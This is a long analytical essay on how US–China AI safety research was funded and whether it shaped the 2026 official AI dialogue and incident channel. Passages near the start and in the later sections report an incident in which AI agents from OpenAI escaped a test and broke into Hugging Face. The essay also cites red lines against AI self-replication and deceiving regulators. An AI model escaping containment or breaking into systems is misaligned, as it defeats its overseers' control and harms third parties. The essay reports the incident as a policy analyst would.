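American companies also help spread the Chinese models that American officials warn about. Remler found that Microsoft was the only large cloud provider to claim that it had rigorously tested a Chinese model before offering it to customers. Amazon and Google had never publicly claimed to have tested the ones they hosted. Anyone who faults Z.ai for publishing no safety results should also fault Amazon and Google.

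The most serious known loss-of-control incident of these months occurred in July, when agents from OpenAI, an American company with a published safety policy, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. This does not show that Chinese laboratories contain their agents better, because the best American models were more capable and so had more opportunity to do damage. American companies and outside investigators also published accounts of what went wrong, while a Chinese developer might never have disclosed a similar escape.

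## Do funding and access bias the analysis?

Foreign readers take judgements about what Chinese officials and scientists believe largely on trust from a few researchers. They cannot repeat the work themselves, as they could with a safety test of an open-weight model, so it matters who funds those researchers and who in China agrees to talk to them.

### The grants

Carnegie's donors are easy to trace. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for a Carnegie project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* records a second two-year award of $443,732 in April 2025 for work led by Sheehan, this time also covering frontier AI companies. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has supplied most of the money that Open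 Philanthropy gives away.

Open Philanthropy had already paid Carnegie to study a similar question about another technology. In December 2017 it recommended $613,380 over three years for a study of how China and India saw the security risks of biotechnology. According to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the researchers were to find out how engaged policymakers in both countries were with those risks and what shaped their thinking. Open Philanthropy's main doubt was whether Carnegie could apply its experience of nuclear policy to biology, where it had little expertise. It also said that finding ways to engage China and India on the subject was important to its own goal of reducing biological risk. It therefore wanted engagement before the research had shown whether anyone in Beijing was interested.

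Several donors support unofficial dialogue directly. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began as a project under the legal and financial sponsorship of the research group FAR.AI and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,167,513 for the forum's work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

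The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly directs money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists $500,000 for the dialogues in 2024. Its full list of grants also includes $580,000 for the forum that year, which FAR.AI received on the forum's behalf. All these grants total just under $2.7 million, though some of the money may have paid for other work.

Tallinn's $580,000 gift came from the fund's regular round, which accepts applications. His $500,000 gift came from a committee that does not consider proposals but approaches organisations it thinks can serve its priorities. Tallinn and two advisers discuss each of the committee's gifts with a handful of anonymous voters. The money for the dialogues therefore reflects a donor's own initiative more clearly than Sheehan's 2025 grant, which came through a request for proposals.

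Nobody has publicly documented who funds Concordia AI. The group has said that it takes no government or political money, and it does not appear among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants from 2019 to 2026. Philanthropy funds both the dialogues and Carnegie's work on Chinese AI policy, but the claim that it also funds Concordia is an assumption.

Brian Tse has links to an organisation that the same donors support. He was a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford and has received $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy for general support. GovAI lists him as the founder of "Concordia Consulting", a name that suggests income from clients. However, his affiliation with GovAI does not show that he received a grant.

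### What a worried donor might want to hear

Open Philanthropy made its grants to Sheehan and the Safe AI Forum under a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI. A funder with that programme will naturally ask whether Chinese experts share its fears. A researcher trying to answer this will search many documents for signs of fear, and can describe a minority view accurately but leave readers thinking most people hold it. Concordia acknowledged that its survey of expert opinion has this limitation, which would apply whoever paid for the survey.

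Some donors may also prefer that the research reach a particular conclusion. In its 2026 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Opponents of such campaigns usually reply that China would carry on. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced his interview with Tse by recalling discussions at a conference in Berkeley, some with technical staff from leading developers, in which people took it for granted that China would never slow down. Evidence that Chinese leaders share campaigners' fears about such AI weakens that reply, so a donor who wants a pause has an interest in researchers finding it.

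The donors' other grants complicate this account. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history of defence work. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, allocated the money to its Technology and Security Policy Center. That grant is almost six times the total of Sheehan's two grants. Open Philanthropy also funded an Oxford project on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft.

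Tallinn's funding has followed the same pattern. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1 million for the RAND centre in 2025, plus a small matching pledge. In 2024 it gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. The fund has also paid for prototypes of "governors" built into AI chips, which could help enforce rules on how buyers use them. A funder seeking friendlier relations with Beijing would be unlikely to make these grants.

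The published criticism of these donors is mostly about their influence in Washington. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish line on China and of casting AI as a new arms race. Effective altruism is a movement for doing as much good as possible, and many of its members and donors worry about AI catastrophe. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) discusses a Politico investigation of AI advisers backed by billionaires, and complains that most people in the network held several roles and had ties to several influence groups at once.

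Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that it funded a variety of AI policy groups, including many that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. He also rejected criticism of its ties to leading AI companies. His first point is a fair answer to the charge that the donors fund only people who agree with them, and the grants to RAND and to the dialogues support it on China policy. But Open Philanthropy made those grants, like Sheehan's, under the same programme on AI risk. If its money biases this field, it probably does so by making advanced AI look exceptionally dangerous, a premise that hawks and supporters of dialogue can share.

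The field is also small enough for a few donors to have a lot of influence. Besides RAND and the Safe AI Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has repeatedly supported IAPS, which published advice on topics for Track 2 talks. The fund has also recommended about $2.4 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab since 2022, not counting matching pledges. When several such groups agree that frontier risk belongs at the top of the US–China agenda, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had different funders.

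### Karnofsky's move to Carnegie

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and oversaw much of its grantmaking, left in 2024 to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. He wanted to reduce a conflict of interest, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He was no longer much involved in grantmaking by then, but people were unsure of his role, and he thought the marriage made that confusion especially unhelpful. He also wanted to get away from the power that donors have over the people they fund.

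Karnofsky planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board after the move, at least for the time being, so one of the funder's directors would be working at an institution it funded. He said he chose Carnegie partly because its leaders took the largest risks from AI seriously, and he singled out China, Sheehan's subject, as especially crucial. Sheehan's second grant came the following year.

There is no public evidence that Karnofsky influenced the award or anything Sheehan wrote. His own project at Carnegie covered early warning signs of dangerous AI capabilities and the protective measures companies should have ready. Still, colleagues knew what he thought mattered, and that can influence people without any instruction. Karnofsky's account also suggests that the money may not have been the main influence. Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, already advocated taking AI risk seriously, so the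 institution might have wanted this research anyway.

### Findings that don't suit the funder

If donors' hopes had shaped Carnegie's research, the effect should have been visible early. Sheehan published his first long paper on China's AI rules in 2023, during the first grant. It did not list frontier risk among the motives for the rules. A researcher eager to please a funder worried about catastrophe could have emphasized the science ministry's earlier call for human control.

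The later work is mixed. Singer and colleagues called the launch of CnAISDA a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, which is generous given how much they found it lacked. But they published those gaps too, so any optimism is in the framing, and the evidence against it appears after the summary.

The timing of Sheehan's most hopeful article doesn't fit a simple account of paid optimism either. He wrote in August 2024 that Chinese views were changing quickly. If the first grant ran for two years from its award, it had already ended, and the second was eight months away. A researcher between grants may have more reason than usual to interest a donor, but in the same article he called binding agreements a long shot, which would weaken a case for funding diplomacy.

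These unwelcome findings are good evidence that nobody dictated conclusions, but weaker evidence that the funding had no effect. A donor who fears frontier risk may welcome a finding that China is neglecting it, since that gives a reason to spend more on persuading Chinese officials or on American security. The donor would be less pleased by the conclusion that frontier risk is the wrong thing to study. Sheehan has come close to that conclusion only in passing, when he reported that Chinese worry about jobs was rising sharply.

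### Access to Beijing

Carnegie's researchers also depend on Chinese officials and scholars agreeing to meet them. Open Philanthropy counted this access as an advantage in 2017, when Carnegie's China centre was at Tsinghua University, later the hub of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews for their study of CnAISDA, and researchers who embarrass their contacts may get fewer interviews in future.

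They still judged the institution severely, but they were kinder about its members' motives than about the government's. Familiarity may have influenced this difference, because foreign researchers can meet the scientists much more easily than they can meet China's leaders. But the best-known members had voiced their fears in public, so anyone can check that part of the judgement without an interview.

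Concordia AI is much closer to the people it writes about. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that the group takes part in committees that set national standards, advises government bodies and helps leading Chinese laboratories and companies write safety frameworks. Kwan Yee Ng has worked there on the research as well as on Track 2 dialogues, the UN and the AI safety summits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Tse has also used the group's findings to argue for a change in American policy.

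As a result, Concordia helps create some of the evidence it reports, such as the framework it wrote with Shanghai AI Lab and the activity of the TC260 working group it has joined. Concordia is right to tell foreigners about both, but its participation makes such work weaker evidence of how far concern has spread in China.

Political limits are harder to detect. Concordia AI does publish material that weakens its case. Its regular newsletter on Chinese developments reported CAICT's low ranking of loss of control and the unflattering results of CAICT's tests of Chinese coding models. In spring 2024 the group wrote that safety projects at China's influential industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security rather than frontier risk, which is close to Alex Colville's argument.

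A censor would not have objected to any of this, since CAICT had already published its own views and Concordia described the associations' priorities without objecting to them. Concordia's focus on frontier risk also leaves out most of what Colville finds dangerous in the party's use of AI. That focus is reasonable for an organisation with a specialised mission, but an organisation in Beijing that simply wished to avoid trouble would also have reason to choose it. Tse observed that the technology and policy worlds are far more intertwined in China than in the United States. He suggested that this might make views on policy more coherent, but it may also leave fewer people free to disagree in public.

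Concordia's test results deserve more trust than its choices about what to leave out. An organisation that wanted to protect Chinese developers would not have published the biological refusal rates that Daniel Remler used against them. CAISI, which had no reason to favour Concordia, also found weaker biological safeguards in Chinese models than in American ones.

The gap in Concordia's accounts matters for this part of its work too. Tse calls Concordia an independent social enterprise, a kind of organisation that often earns fees from clients, but he did not say whether the laboratories it advises pay for the advice. If any of the 15 developers on the monitoring platform pays, Concordia would be scoring its own customers, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a grant from an American foundation. Publishing a list of clients and donors would settle the question.

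## Did the reports make US–China dialogue seem feasible?

Supporters of dialogue got much of what they had asked for in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed on official AI talks in May, their negotiators held a first session in September, and days later the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Researchers had argued for years that Chinese concern about AI safety was real, but the talks alone don't show that their work had any effect. Advocates can quote a report that no official has read, and officials can use one to defend a decision they have already made. It is harder to establish that officials used the research than that advocates did, and harder still to establish that the talks happened because of it.

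### How advocates used the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants governments to halt the development of AI that would surpass human abilities. Opponents often reply that China would never agree. MIRI's April 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists as evidence of "their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". MIRI reissued the memo in July, opening with Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, including his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

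Carnegie and Concordia AI supplied little of this material. Of the July edition's 18 notes, one cites the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA and another cites an interview, published by Concordia, in which the scientist Zeng Yi said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. Most of the others cite speeches, declarations and news reports that MIRI could have found without help.

MIRI also used the Carnegie paper selectively. It took the names of CnAISDA's leaders from the paper and called the network "China's own AI safety institute", but left out everything the researchers had found the network lacked. The memo dates the network's founding to June 2025, when Carnegie published the paper, instead of February.

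The April edition quoted *The Economist*, which read the Third Plenum's clause on AI as Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took AI doomers' fears seriously. This is a much stronger reading than Sheehan's. MIRI dropped the quotation in July, perhaps because Xi's speech had made it unnecessary.

The officials in the memo mostly call for rules under the United Nations or for cooperation in general. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, came closest to MIRI's position when he told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". None of the officials offers to limit China's own development.

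MIRI's evidence supports dialogue much better than it supports a halt, as some of the scientists it cites have since made clear. Xue Lan, whom MIRI lists among those worried that superhuman AI could be deadly, moderated a forum in Hong Kong around the beginning of December 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again urged caution. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the event, Xue said that AI had already begun to improve itself, but he did not want to slow development. Gao Wen told the forum that development mattered most, and that restrictions should apply only to systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.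 The experts favoured working with the United States on safety risks.

Jack Clark of Anthropic based his remark about shared safety risks on Shanghai AI Lab's tests, not on a survey of Chinese opinion. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, so his example also shows that an American can accept that there is Chinese concern about AI safety without wanting to concede anything to Beijing.

Concordia's research has reached columnists such as Thorbecke. Other researchers also use it in their own work, which is less visible but probably more important.

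### What analysts and former officials thought feasible

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents from the two countries. The government documents came from a public database and Concordia AI's first survey. Bilingual researchers read each text line by line and labelled passages by risk or governance method, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University archive. Two of the authors then graded the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

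The researchers found at least moderate overlap between US and Chinese documents on every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries' documents call for users to know more about the systems they use and express concern about unreliable systems. The researchers left out international declarations to see what each government tells its own people. This makes the results more convincing, since Beijing is unlikely to have written its domestic documents mainly to impress foreigners.

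There are reasons to treat the grades as rough. The set contains about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, though the number of passages is closer, and the American company papers come from only three developers. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often different readers would have labelled a passage the same way, and settled disagreements by discussion. They finished the analysis in June 2024, and the following January Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, one of the richest American sources in the set. They acknowledge this, but argue that American interest in technical standards, export controls and limited talks with Beijing had survived the change of president.

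Similar wording can also hide a disagreement. One of the Chinese texts behind the strong grade for transparency is TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI, which also sets out how companies should screen for forbidden content. An American regulator could agree with its drafters that users deserve information about a model but reject nearly all their rules on what the model may tell users.

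Agreement between documents doesn't show that negotiators could get anything done. The former diplomat Jay Kimmel asked about that more directly in a poll published shortly before the September 2026 summit. He took some of its 12 topics from a version of Siddiqui and colleagues' paper, which had drawn on Concordia's survey, so the research reached a former official indirectly.

The 13 people in Kimmel's poll scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and on value, meaning how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. When Kimmel combined the two scores, the top four topics were models that could help people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

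The seven former US officials had given only one of these four, nuclear risk, a better than even chance. The other three were probably chosen for their importance, and because the six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work were more optimistic.

The groups were so small that if one of the seven officials had changed a score from 1 to 5, the officials' average would have risen by more than half a point. The poll also can't show why the second group was more hopeful. Its members may have read the research or met worried Chinese scientists, but hopeful people are also more likely to join such dialogues. Kimmel concluded that AI safety advocates needed to change how they address policymakers worn down by years of failed talks. If the reports made dialogue seem feasible, they did so mainly for people who already attended it.

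### Unofficial talks and the nuclear statement

Brookings and Tsinghua University began their dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, four years before Concordia's first survey. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023, the month that survey came out. The reports could not have prompted either series, and the organisers must already have believed that Chinese experts were worth talking to.

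The scientists went further at their meetings than any government has. At the first, at Ditchley Park in England, they called for coordinated global action. At a later meeting in Beijing, they listed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. The US and Chinese governments have not put either red line into a bilateral agreement. TC260's framework describes AI that copies itself, so ideas like the scientists' are easier to find in China's domestic documents than in its diplomacy with Washington.

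Some unofficial visitors could reach China's top leaders without a conference. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, discussed the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks with Xi in 2023. If anything outside government influenced Xi that year, it is more likely to have been that conversation than a 160-page survey in English.

Biden administration officials did not need much persuading to talk with China about AI. Biden and Xi endorsed AI talks only a few weeks after Concordia's survey appeared, and diplomats usually prepare such summits for months. Sheehan's article on changing Chinese views came out in August 2024, after the Geneva meeting. The research may have given officials useful background, but it came too late to explain why they wanted to talk.

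The clearest result of that period was the leaders' November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), Concordia wrote that the Geneva dialogue "produced" this agreement later the same year. The dialogue did come first, but MacCarthy and Schonander's explanation, that each government already favoured the policy, would account for the agreement without it.

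The statement's focus on nuclear weapons also counts against a large role for the reports. Concordia's surveys leave out autonomous weapons, and Carnegie's work on China has concentrated on civilian regulation and frontier models. If anyone outside government helped make an agreement on nuclear weapons possible, it was more likely the Brookings and Tsinghua group, which studied military uses of AI from the start.

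After that statement the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026, though research and unofficial contact increased. Concordia published two more editions of its survey, Carnegie published its study of CnAISDA, and Concordia's count of unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West rose from eight in spring 2024 to 12. The growing evidence that Chinese experts were worried did not bring American officials back to talks in 2025, when Vance and his colleagues were dismissing AI safety altogether.

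### From Beijing to Washington

Several Chinese scholars wanted official talks before the two leaders met. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the governments to revive their dialogue at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich the next month. Just before Trump arrived in Beijing in May, the *People's Daily* named AI safety, alongside climate change, as a challenge the two countries shared. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety.

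The United States and China agreed to hold talks at the summit of 13–15 May but published no agenda. Bessent, who wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, named the planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important results, along with trade and investment.

That week Chinese experts published more detailed proposals, which AI Safety in China summarised in English. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a broad agreement was unrealistic and recommended narrow ones, including exchanges on how to test models and a way for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring Britain, France and Russia into the nuclear understanding and to work out detailed rules for applying it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also called for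 incident reports, provided that China would not be "folded passively" into safety rules that America had written alone.

Four months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, which is the best evidence that unofficial experts influenced the content of the talks. Xiao and Cai had raised the idea before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and made it look urgent, and Concordia had presented it to American readers. The sequence resembles the one Sheehan found in Chinese regulation. But hotlines are an old idea in diplomacy between rival powers, and officials who had just read about escaped agents could have thought of one on their own.

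Bessent had suggested a wait of four to eight weeks before the talks, but he first discussed AI with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, some 18 weeks after the summit. They met in New York at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, and Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) covered trade and AI together. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tariff negotiators had replaced the diplomats and security officials who led the Geneva talks.

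Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement in Washington a few days later, agreeing to set up the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry's text has "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but three days later a Chinese spokesman was still using the term "AI" in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He added that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global governance. Kimmel had hoped the leaders would at least affirm that catastrophic risks required the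 two countries to talk, but the published wording on "risks and benefits" is weaker.

Some people familiar with the unofficial talks became more hopeful. The state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), which had earlier warned of containment, interviewed a California state senator, a former OpenAI engineer and central participants in the unofficial dialogues for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It concluded that cooperation looked more likely than a few months before. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that the two sides would discuss specific problems in November.

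The account listed questions the agreement had left open, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Stephen Wu, an American investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026), asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Kimmel's example of the danger is Obama and Xi's 2015 promise not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. It depended on proving a government's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge, and it didn't last long.

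### The November exchange

Bessent described the plan for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sheehan had recommended exchanges on testing that July, and Siddiqui earlier, so Bessent's agenda was close to what the researchers wanted. But he justified the talks by citing the spread of powerful models, the danger of misunderstanding and the need to manage competition. He did not present the talks as a response to research on Chinese opinion.

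Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both governments mean it, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

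The agreement is also much less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the meeting contains it. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes the two countries preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but mentions no limit on military systems. The report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Until Beijing confirms the understanding in its own words, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's description of a conversation.

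Negotiators were to hold the working-level exchange separately. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the two sides met on the 27th, and so whether they agreed on what counts as an incident.

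### Other reasons for the talks

The best-supported explanation for Washington's change of mind between 2025 and 2026 is that AI became more dangerous in ways officials could see. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a striking ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Just before the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as a reason why managing AI had become a global problem. Bessent's concern about non-state actors fits this explanation, since a criminal group with such a model could attack either country.

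The summer's escapes gave both governments a reason to want the incident channel in particular. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. But the same abilities also divided the two countries over who should have the technology, and in June Washington restricted foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models.

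Confidence in the American lead may also have helped. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him room to approve AI talks. That is plausible politically, because a president who feels he is winning can talk without looking weak. Bessent has instead described the lead as a defence, telling CNBC that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. But the United States was also ahead in 2025, when it did not want to talk, so the lead can't explain the change by itself.

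Trade explains more about the form of the talks. The AI sessions share negotiators, preparations and much of their timetable with the tariff talks, and both governments had reasons to want an agreement that was easy to add to each summit. Beijing also had an interest in the wider relationship, and the Chinese spokesman called the AI exchanges "integral" to a relationship of "strategic stability". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, used the same phrase for the American aim. In November alone, the two militaries held talks in Washington on crisis communication and in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea, and they were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An AI incident channel looks less remarkable beside these military talks, and the two countries might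 have set one up even if nobody had studied Chinese views of AI safety.

It should soon be easier to see how much the AI talks depend on trade. The tariff truce runs out in January 2027, and Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) reported in late November that Washington was preparing new duties on Chinese goods. If the AI talks stop when the truce does, they were mainly part of the trade bargain. If negotiators keep meeting through a tariff fight, it would suggest that both governments want the talks for their own sake, as Sheehan and Concordia have argued they should.
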